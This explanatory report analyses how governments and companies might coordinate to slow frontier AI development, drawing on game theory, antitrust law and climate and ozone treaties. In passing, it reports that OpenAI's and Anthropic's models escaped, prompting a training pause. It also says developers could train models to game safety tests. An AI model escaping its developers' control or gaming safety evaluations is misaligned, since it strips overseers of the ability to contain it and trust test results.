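Supporters of modest first steps argue that governments rarely begin with strict limits. A weak agreement brings the parties into regular contact and gives them shared facts, and they can add limits once they trust one another. The standard example is ozone, on which governments adopted a convention without limits in 1985 and a protocol with limits in 1987. There are some signs of a similar progression in AI. The Paris Declaration of 2026 builds explicitly on the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the network of safety institutes, and it is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration.

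Sceptics reply that the ozone agreement is famous because it is unusual. *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (Downs, Danish and Barsoom, 2000) examined environmental agreements and found little evidence that starting with a broad, shallow agreement leads to deeper cooperation later. Like company promises, weak agreements can also make it look as if something has been done. The AI summits fit the sceptics' view better, since three years of declarations brought in more countries without adding obligations. The military summits lost signatories as their texts became more detailed.

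Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suggested a different route in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), in which a few states that want deep cooperation start by setting demanding rules and admit others only when they are ready to accept them. This is difficult for AI because the governments keenest on strict rules have little AI development of their own to restrain. Britain is a partial exception, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, but Google did not sign the Paris Declaration. A strict agreement among the keen states could control which models companies sell in their markets, as the EU's law does, but training could continue in the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement could directly limit frontier development.

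Gradual growth may also be too slow for AI. The ozone limits came two and a half years after the first convention, which is quick for a treaty. At the recent pace measured by METR, the time horizons of AI models would double about eight times in that period. But governments can move faster after an alarming event. The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration both came within about four months of the news that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had escaped, and the September text refers directly to such incidents.

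## Why is it hard for rivals to slow down together?

A developer that presses ahead while its rivals hold back can take their customers and staff, even if all of them would be better off holding back together. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly among countries that pollute. Their models suggest that a handful of rivals can sometimes restrain themselves without outside enforcement, but that deep restraint rarely lasts when there are many. Frontier AI has few developers, which makes restraint easier. But the rewards for being ahead are enormous, Chinese developers are close behind, and American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree on any slowdown.

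### Two companies

Suppose two companies share a market worth 100. They get 50 each if both hold back or both race. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Racing also creates a risk of disaster, which hurts both companies equally. One company racing costs each of them an expected 20, and a second one racing adds another 10. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B holds back | B races |
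|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| A races | 60, 0 | 20, 20 |

Whatever company B does, company A does better by racing. If B slows down, A gets 60 by racing and 50 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 20 by racing and 0 by slowing down. The same is true for B, so both race and get 20, although both could have had 50 by slowing down. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises doesn't solve it, because each company still gains by breaking its promise.

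Now suppose that the first company to race creates an expected loss of 40 instead of 20, while the second still adds 10:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | −20, 40 |
| A races | 40, −20 | 0, 0 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does, but to race if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If A believes B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 50*p* − 20(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 40*p*, so A should hold back only if *p* is above two-thirds. Inspections could be enough to produce restraint if they make A more confident that B is holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty would also be needed, because A would race even if it were certain that B was holding back.

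In both tables, racing gains a company 30 in market share, whatever its rival does. If the extra expected loss from racing is below 30 for both the first and second company to race, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is above 30 for the first but below 30 for the second, the game is a stag hunt. If it is above 30 for both, neither company wants to race and they don't need an agreement.

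Whether a company slows down depends on how much it gains by being ahead, how much of the harm it would bear itself, and how much risk one more racer adds. A company will give little weight to a disaster that mostly hurts strangers unless it is liable for the harm. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated will also see little reason to hold back. If the first dangerous model adds a lot of risk and later ones add little, the escape clauses in safety frameworks fit a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do.

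An offer like Altman's to slow down alongside rivals could come from a company in either game, because in both a company would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. A company's behavior once it is confident that its rivals have slowed would be better evidence of which game it is in.

Real companies also face this choice more than once. If A cheats this year, B can race next year, and that threat can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. But the threat works only if B notices the cheating in time and a short lead isn't decisive. AI that speeds up its own development could make a short lead decisive.

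### Ten parties

With more parties, each can also hope to benefit from the others' restraint without joining in. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies agreements that no outside authority can enforce, and that therefore last only if each member prefers to stay. A simple example with ten identical parties shows the reasoning.

In a simple model, ten parties each choose an amount of restraint, *q*. Every party gains 1 from each unit of total restraint, *R*, whoever supplies it, and loses *q*²/2 from its own. If each party maximises its own payoff, it adds restraint until the marginal loss, *q*, equals the gain of 1, so it chooses *q* = 1. Total restraint is then 10, and each party gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If the parties maximise their joint payoff, they count the gain to all ten from each unit, so each chooses *q* = 10. Total restraint is then 100, and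 each party gets 100 − 50 = 50.

Suppose one party leaves and returns to *q* = 1. The other nine reduce theirs to *q* = 9, since each unit of restraint now benefits only nine members. Total restraint falls to 82, but the party that left gives up only 0.5 through its own restraint, so its net benefit is 81.5, up from 50 as a member.

In general, a coalition of *k* members chooses *q* = *k*, so total restraint is *k*² + 10 − *k*:

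| Members | Restraint by each member | Total restraint | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

A member stays in the coalition if it gets at least as much as it would as an outsider to the smaller coalition left behind. A member of a four-party coalition gets 14 but would get 15.5 by leaving, so that coalition is unstable. A member of a three-party coalition gets 11.5 either way and has no reason to leave. For a coalition of *k* parties, staying is at least as good as leaving when (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0, so three is the largest stable size. With a coalition of three, the ten parties together get 143, compared with 95 when each acts alone and 500 under full cooperation, which is about 12 percent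 of the possible gain.

That condition does not depend on the number of parties. An agreement with three members would include everyone if there were three parties, but only a tiny minority if there were a hundred. This fits Barrett's conclusion that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

The limit of three depends on the assumptions, and four of them matter most:

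- The members always choose the depth that is best for them jointly. If all ten agreed on just *q* = 2, total restraint would be 20, more than the three-party coalition achieves. A party that left would gain only 0.5, and would lose even that if the others together cut their restraint by more than 0.5.
- When a party leaves, the others only trim their restraint. If they abandoned it altogether, the party would fall from 50 to 9.5 and would stay.
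- Nothing else rewards members or punishes outsiders, as a trade penalty would.
- Restraint adds up, whoever supplies it. In AI the danger may depend mostly on the least careful developer, in which case restraint by the others achieves little until the last one joins.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used a different game and found that the limit varies with the problem. Three countries can be too many for some problems, and even 200 can be a "small" number for others. Real environmental agreements are also much larger than three, with 25 members on average, according to the economist Bård Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. But many of them may be shallow, like the agreement on *q* = 2, so their size is weak evidence that a demanding limit on AI could attract as many members.

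### A race with one winner

In Barrett's model, outsiders benefit from other parties' restraint but do not take their customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest closer to an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

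Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *n* teams are racing and none knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, where *µ* is the importance of capability in deciding the race. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so the team gains *εes*/*µ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and the extra risk of *ε* in those cases is an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. Safety rises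 with *µ*, because cutting safety helps a team less when capability mostly decides the race.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

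In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. A team has a reason to skimp on safety if it knows that it is behind, or that it leads but a rival is close. At the lower enmity, though, teams are safer knowing every team's capability than knowing only their own. When each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high, adding teams reduces the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that skimped on safety.

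When every team knows all teams' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The leader can therefore be cautious roughly in proportion to its lead. AI companies are fairly close to this case, since they publish benchmark results and outsiders rank their models within days.

The information in the model is about capability, so this doesn't necessarily count against other kinds of transparency. An inspector's report on a rival's safeguards, for example, could make a company more willing to keep its own. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy about capability can make it harder to build trust.

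The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that one team wins everything and that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Real companies share the market, and carelessness can slow them down, as OpenAI found when it paused training after a model escaped.

The idea of a race has critics too. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it means to lead in AI, since one country may have the best AI model while the other uses AI in more factories and hospitals. A better AI model doesn't produce drones without minerals, factories and engineers, and a lead may last only about a month. If leads are that brief and narrow, a race model with a finishing line exaggerates the reward for skimping on safety, though it may be more accurate if AI soon improves itself. Talk of a race can also raise enmity by persuading each side that the other's success would be a disaster,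 and in the race model higher enmity means less safety.

### The incentives in 2026

The small number of frontier companies makes cooperation easier. If three or four American companies account for most frontier development, they can watch one another, and each knows that its choice matters. In Barrett's model, three identical companies could cooperate fully, but the model does not account for the customers that one of them could win by defecting.

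The money at stake makes cooperation harder. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Even one percent of that is $300 billion. Karpf accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was winning the race, and argues that the industry should not regulate itself.

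Amodei replies that competition can also reward safety, which he calls a race to the top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice. In the two-company game, this reduces the gain from racing. It probably works best for practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a risk report. A company could lose far more by slowing down than by missing out on a few recruits. Mowshowitz adds that a company can set this kind of example from second place, so wanting to set one doesn't justify racing to be first.

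### How long a delay does the lead over China allow?

Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity. Both estimates concern models that people can already use. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese companies may have some too.

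The American lead limits how much progress American developers can give up without being overtaken. If they lose *D* months of progress and Chinese developers lose *C*, a lead of *L* months becomes *L* − *D* + *C*. To avoid falling behind, the Americans must keep *D* at or below *L* + *C*. If only the Americans slowed to half speed, a three-month lead would last six months instead of the three it would last under a full pause, but they would still give up three months of progress.

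| Delay by American developers | Delay needed in China if the lead is 3 months | If the lead is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | None | None |
| 1 year | 9 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 21 months | 17 months |
| 5 years | 57 months | 53 months |

Anthropic's six-week delay fits within either estimate of the lead. If a delay is much longer than the lead, China has to delay for nearly as long. Some of China's delay might happen without a deal, because followers learn from leaders and may slow down when the leaders do. Export controls on chips could slow China further.

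### Can the democracies slow down enough without China?

Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In September he argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. But Bauschard reports that Amodei accepts democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead.

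A lead of three to seven months cannot by itself give democracies the extra year or two. Amodei's plan includes maintaining export controls and, as its third step, seeking coordination with China. Mowshowitz, who agrees with Amodei here, summarises Amodei's view as that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

The AI Futures Project thinks this underestimates the problem. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, although Amodei doesn't say so directly. Lifland's group believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed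 determined to race regardless, the group would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China by other means.

The two sides therefore have quite similar fallback positions and disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to align AI far more capable than people. The AI Futures Project doubts that researchers are only a year or two from aligning such AI with high confidence, even with AI's help. Nobody can measure how long it will take, and the models that might settle the question don't exist yet. Lifland is right, though, that a slowdown of several years would need China to take part.

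China might refuse to join a slowdown. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade. An equal pause would keep China in second place by freezing the gap between the two countries. A common ceiling on capabilities would let China catch up, but the United States would have to give up its lead.

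A bigger American lead allows more caution at home, but pursuing one is risky because it may make China less willing to wait. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to a lasting advantage.

### Is it legal for companies to agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law allows a company to slow down alone, as Anthropic has. But if competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, customers may get worse products than they would have under competition, and a court could treat the agreement like one to limit output. This discourages companies from slowing down together, even though each would lose less that way than by slowing down alone.

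Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in California on 18 September 2026, seeking an injunction and triple damages. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the case rests on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, but they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

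To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, and similar public statements are not enough. The weeks of joint work could help the plaintiffs if the companies discussed pace and not just safety standards. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged harm as falling on paid subscribers. That harm may be hard to show when models are improving faster than ever.

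A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended on safety grounds. One of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case may prevent courts from weighing safety against harm to competition. Others think ordinary antitrust analysis can already tell narrow safety cooperation from a disguised cartel.

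The narrowest proposed antitrust exemption would cover only sharing information about threats. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed such a bill in July 2026, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Congress had not enacted any exemption by the time the consumers sued, and one for threat information would not have covered an agreement on the pace of AI development.

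AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a much broader antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable because companies that could agree on pace could also agree on prices or ways to keep out newcomers.

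Most of the experts in the Chamber of Commerce's survey oppose an exemption but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. For example, companies could describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to challenge it. A letter would be quicker than legislation and easier to withdraw, but it doesn't stop consumers from suing, so it would not have prevented *Buist*. American permission also wouldn't apply in Europe, where, as Constantin notes, companies have nobody to ask for a waiver.

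Legislation that slowed every frontier developer would avoid most of these problems. Companies that comply with the same law have not made an agreement with one another, and American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a law. Another reason to prefer regulation, according to one of the Chamber's experts, is that the leading developers have shown that their own incentives do not keep AI safe.

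## What did climate and ozone agreements achieve?

The 1987 Montreal Protocol almost ended production of the main chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Climate treaties have achieved much less. The Kyoto Protocol probably reduced emissions within the countries that accepted limits, but some of those emissions may have moved elsewhere. Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own targets, which are too weak to meet the treaty's goals even if every country keeps to them. Industry programmes without penalties have the poorest record.

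### Voluntary programmes in industry

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme resembles the AI companies' promises in several ways. The industry's main American trade association launched it in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and hurt the whole industry's reputation. Members adopted more than 100 management practices, but they set their own pollution targets and graded their own progress. The association could expel members that fell short, but King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reported in 2000 that it had never done so.

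Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic emissions to the government, whether or not they belong to any programme. King and Lenox used ten years of these reports from 3,606 chemical factories, about a third of which belonged to members. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and products. Nobody can yet make a comparable measurement for AI safety.

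The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a typical member could truthfully report great progress. But members improved no faster than non-members, and in some comparisons more slowly. This gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the safer conclusion is that joining made no measurable difference. The programme may still have helped indirectly. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, perhaps because the programme drew critics' attention to them, and comparing the two groups would miss this effect.

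Companies that polluted more than expected were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen", since outsiders found it harder to tell good companies from bad ones when all had signed the same code. They contrast this with the American nuclear industry, whose association inspects its members' plants. That association has twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case shut the plant down. The chemical association had no such regulator to back it, and antitrust law limited the penalties it could impose.

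Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002 the association had replaced its codes and added a security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King has since concluded, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance. The White House accord of 2026 uses third parties, but whether it also carries a threat of regulation depends on how the government responds to a bad audit.

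European carmakers made a more precise promise in 1998, when their association told the European Commission that new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide (CO<sub>2</sub>) per kilometre by 2008, down from 186 grams in 1995. The average in 2008 was about 154 grams, so the industry achieved roughly 70 percent of the promised cut. The target applied to the industry as a whole, so no single company had broken a commitment.

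The EU replaced the promise with a regulation in 2009. It required an average of 130 grams by 2015, gave each manufacturer its own target and set fines for every gram above it. By 2015 the average was about 120 grams. Emissions had fallen by about 2.5 grams a year under the promise and fell by nearly 5 grams a year afterwards. Part of this fall appeared only in the laboratory, because carmakers also got better at the test. By 2015 new cars emitted around 40 percent more on the road than in the laboratory, a much wider gap than in the early 2000s. A limit that relied on AI safety tests would give developers a similar reason to train their models to do well on those tests.

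The Net-Zero Banking Alliance shows how quickly a voluntary group can collapse. Banks formed it in 2021 with the UN's support and promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. Republican politicians attacked it as a possible breach of US antitrust law, and the six largest American banks left between December 2024 and January 2025. The remaining members loosened the rules in April 2025, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left anyway, and in October the members voted to close the alliance. Banks had come under political pressure for staying and faced few consequences for leaving.

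### The Kyoto Protocol

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, and it took effect in 2005. It gave industrialised countries individual limits on greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, which together came to about 5 percent below 1990 levels. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. A country that emitted more than its limit could still comply by buying spare allowances from other countries or credits from projects that cut emissions abroad.

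All 36 countries that fully took part in the Kyoto Protocol complied with it. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that only nine of them, including Japan, Spain and Norway, exceeded their emissions limits, and all nine made up the difference with allowances and credits.

But some of the limits were very easy to meet. Russia and Ukraine, for instance, only had to stay at their 1990 levels, and their emissions had already fallen by more than a third when Soviet industry collapsed. Critics called the resulting spare allowances "hot air". Shishlov and colleagues found that the 36 countries would have complied as a group even without these allowances. The 2008 financial crisis helped by cutting industrial output. The 36 countries did not include the United States or Canada, which would both have had great trouble complying.

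The Kyoto Protocol had a penalty for countries that exceeded their emissions limits. According to the UNFCCC, the UN climate treaty system that includes the protocol, such a country had to make up the difference in the next period, plus 30 percent, so a country that was 100 million tonnes over would lose 130 million tonnes of its next allowance. It also had to submit a plan for returning to compliance and could not sell allowances in the meantime.

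The penalty took effect only if the country accepted a limit for the next period, and no country had to. A government that expected to be punished could ask for a looser limit or stay out. Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6 percent below 1990 levels, but in 2010 they were about 17 percent above. In December 2011 it announced that it would withdraw, and its environment minister said complying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, two weeks before the period ended, so Canada never faced the penalty.

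### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

Kyoto's effect depends on what its members would have emitted without it, and researchers have estimated this in different ways:

| Study | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* | Countries with and without limits, before and after ratification | Domestic emissions about 7% lower; carbon footprints no lower |
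| Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol* | Ratifying countries as a group, against a "No-Kyoto" scenario | Emissions about 7% lower |
| Almer and Winkler, in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* | Major emitters, each against a mix of similar places without limits | Very little evidence of a reduction |

A country's carbon footprint counts the emissions caused by what its people consume and invest in, wherever the goods are made. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes at home, and its imports account for 10 million tonnes more than its exports. Its footprint is 110 million. If it then closes a steelworks and buys the steel abroad, its home emissions might fall to 93 million while emissions from net imports rise to 17 million. Under Kyoto's rules it has cut its emissions by 7 percent, but its footprint is still 110 million because the emissions have moved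 abroad, which is called leakage.

Aichele and Felbermayr concluded that leakage had cancelled the emissions cuts, and that Kyoto had "at best no effect" on global emissions. Imported emissions rose by about 14 percentage points as a share of domestic emissions. Countries willing to accept limits might have cut emissions anyway, so Aichele and Felbermayr predicted each country's Kyoto status from whether it had joined the International Criminal Court. That decision probably reflects a country's attitude to treaties and should not itself affect emissions.

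Aichele and Felbermayr's result has two weaknesses. First, according to an earlier version of the study, the data cover 40 countries and stop in 2007, a year before the limits applied. Second, that version notes that most countries ratified Kyoto in 2002, the first year of China's membership of the World Trade Organization. The share of emissions embodied in trade stayed at about 9 percent from 1995 until then, and rose to 15 percent by 2007. They allow for trends that affect all countries alike, but China's entry may have affected rich countries with Kyoto limits more than others.

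A separate study, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011), estimated that the limits raised the carbon in imports from countries without limits by around 8 percent. That increase would offset a 7 percent domestic cut only if those imports carried almost as much carbon as the importing country's total domestic emissions, and they usually carry far less. Unless exports also fell a good deal, this suggests that leakage cancelled only part of the cut.

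Maamoun's figure is the same size as Aichele and Felbermayr's estimate for domestic emissions, although it is often contrasted with these findings. In Climate Foresight's interview *Yes, it was a success*, she explains her method using Germany as an example. She estimates what Germany would have emitted without Kyoto from a weighted average of countries that had no limits but resembled Germany in income, industry and population. She then compares the ratifying countries as a group with their constructed counterparts. Her result shows that Kyoto reduced its members' domestic emissions. Maamoun accepts that leakage was a problem, and her result is compatible with a smaller effect on global emissions.

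Part of that change came through domestic law. The EU set up a carbon market in 2005, largely to meet its Kyoto limits, and required power stations and factories to hold a permit for every tonne they emitted. A power company could not withdraw from EU law the way Canada withdrew from the treaty. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that the market cut CO2 emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8 percent, between 2008 and 2016, almost half of what EU governments had promised under Kyoto.

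### The Paris Agreement

Governments designed the Paris Agreement of 2015 to include the countries that Kyoto had left out. It works in a five-year cycle:

1. Each country sets its own pledge.
2. It reports on its emissions and its progress.
3. All countries together review how far they are from the treaty's goals.
4. Each country makes a new pledge, which should be more ambitious than its last.

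The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C. It requires each country to make a pledge and report on it, but not to meet it. A committee can advise a country that fails to report, but cannot penalize it. The Seoul commitments on AI are similar in that each company writes its own thresholds, but unlike the treaty, they have no regular joint review.

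Nearly every country joined, but the pledges are weak. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) summarises the UN Environment Programme's latest Emissions Gap Report, published in October. Its figures, some of them from the report's own summary as reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), show the distance between pledges and goals:

| Cut in global emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
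|---|---|---|
| New pledges, met in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Path that stays below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Path that overshoots 1.5°C and returns to it by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

The UN report no longer includes a path that keeps warming at or near 1.5°C throughout, because countries have missed the chance to follow one. According to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming this century, and pledges met in full would lead to 2.6°C, which is still 0.6°C above the 2°C mark. So weak pledges are a larger problem for the Paris Agreement than failure to meet them.

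Defenders of the treaty reply that the outlook has improved. When countries adopted it, projected warming was 3 to 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Emissions have grown an average of 0.8 percent a year since 2016, compared with 1.7 percent between 1990 and 2015.

Small changes in the projections mean little, however. In 2025, projected warming under countries' pledges fell from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C, but University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of the improvement to changes in method and notes that American withdrawal from the treaty would cancel another 0.1°C. A year later the projection was back at 2.6°C. The fall since 2015 is larger than these revisions and is probably real.

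It is much harder to say how much of this the Paris Agreement caused. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Government support helped make them cheap, but Germany's subsidies and China's investment in solar factories began years before Paris. The UN report finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, though a country can adopt such policies without a treaty. Researchers could compare Kyoto's members with non-members, but almost every country joined Paris, so there are hardly any non-members to compare.

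The Paris Agreement probably deserves some credit. Britain, for example, raised its legal target to net-zero emissions in 2019 after asking its advisers what the agreement required. But such cases have not been enough to reduce global emissions. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their combined emissions by 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

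Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere, break apart and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had established that CFCs caused the hole.

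The United States had a strong reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting them, even if no other country did, would bring Americans more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from cancer deaths avoided over the following century and a half, at a cost of about $21 billion. This corresponds to the case in the previous section's two-company game where a player loses by racing even if its rival races. Governments facing such figures had little reason to cheat on an agreement.

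Fewer than two dozen large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Regulators could therefore limit production at a few factories instead of monitoring millions of refrigerator owners. These companies were also well placed to develop and sell the replacements. Customers wanted cold food and dry insulation, and did not care which gas provided them. Once a legal limit made CFCs scarce, there was a market for more expensive substitutes.

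Governments started with modest targets and tightened them as substitutes appeared. The first version of the Montreal Protocol required countries to freeze production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and halve both by 1999. In 1990 the parties agreed to end production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. They could do this quickly because a large majority of parties can tighten the timetable for chemicals the protocol already covers, and the change binds every party without new ratification.

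A company could have avoided the protocol's limits by moving its CFC factory to a country outside the treaty. To prevent this, the protocol banned parties from trading CFCs with non-parties, and later from importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. Each country that joined shrank the market open to non-parties. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, joined in 1992. A non-party could escape the ban by showing that it already obeyed the limits, so countries were not punished merely for refusing to sign.

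China and India were unwilling to pay for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. The parties gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and in 1990 created a fund to cover the added cost of switching, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries have since paid several billion dollars into the fund, a small sum compared with the benefits.

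The protocol's compliance procedure relies first on assistance. A country that expects to miss a target can report itself, and a committee of ten parties then recommends assistance, a warning or the loss of rights under the treaty, including trading rights. Russia said in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The parties supported international aid for closing its factories, but made the aid conditional on progress and restricted Russia's CFC exports. Russia stopped production in 2000, four years late.

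By 2010 countries had almost entirely stopped making CFCs. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the Montreal Protocol has reduced warming by considerably more than Kyoto's first-period limits were meant to. The treaty caused only part of the decline in CFCs. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and by 1990 many countries had cut their use further than the protocol then required. But poorer countries' use was growing, and without the fund and the trade ban they would probably have kept buying CFCs, which were cheaper than the substitutes.

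### How scientists caught illegal CFC-11

Countries report their own CFC production, but a government may not know about a secret factory or may choose not to report it. Measurements of the air revealed the worst known breach of the Montreal Protocol.

CFC-11 is a gas that makes insulating foam expand. After the worldwide ban in 2010, the only emissions should have come from old foam and equipment, and the amount in the air should have kept falling steadily. In 2018, US government scientists reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which suggested a new source in the north, and other gases in the same air samples pointed to East Asia.

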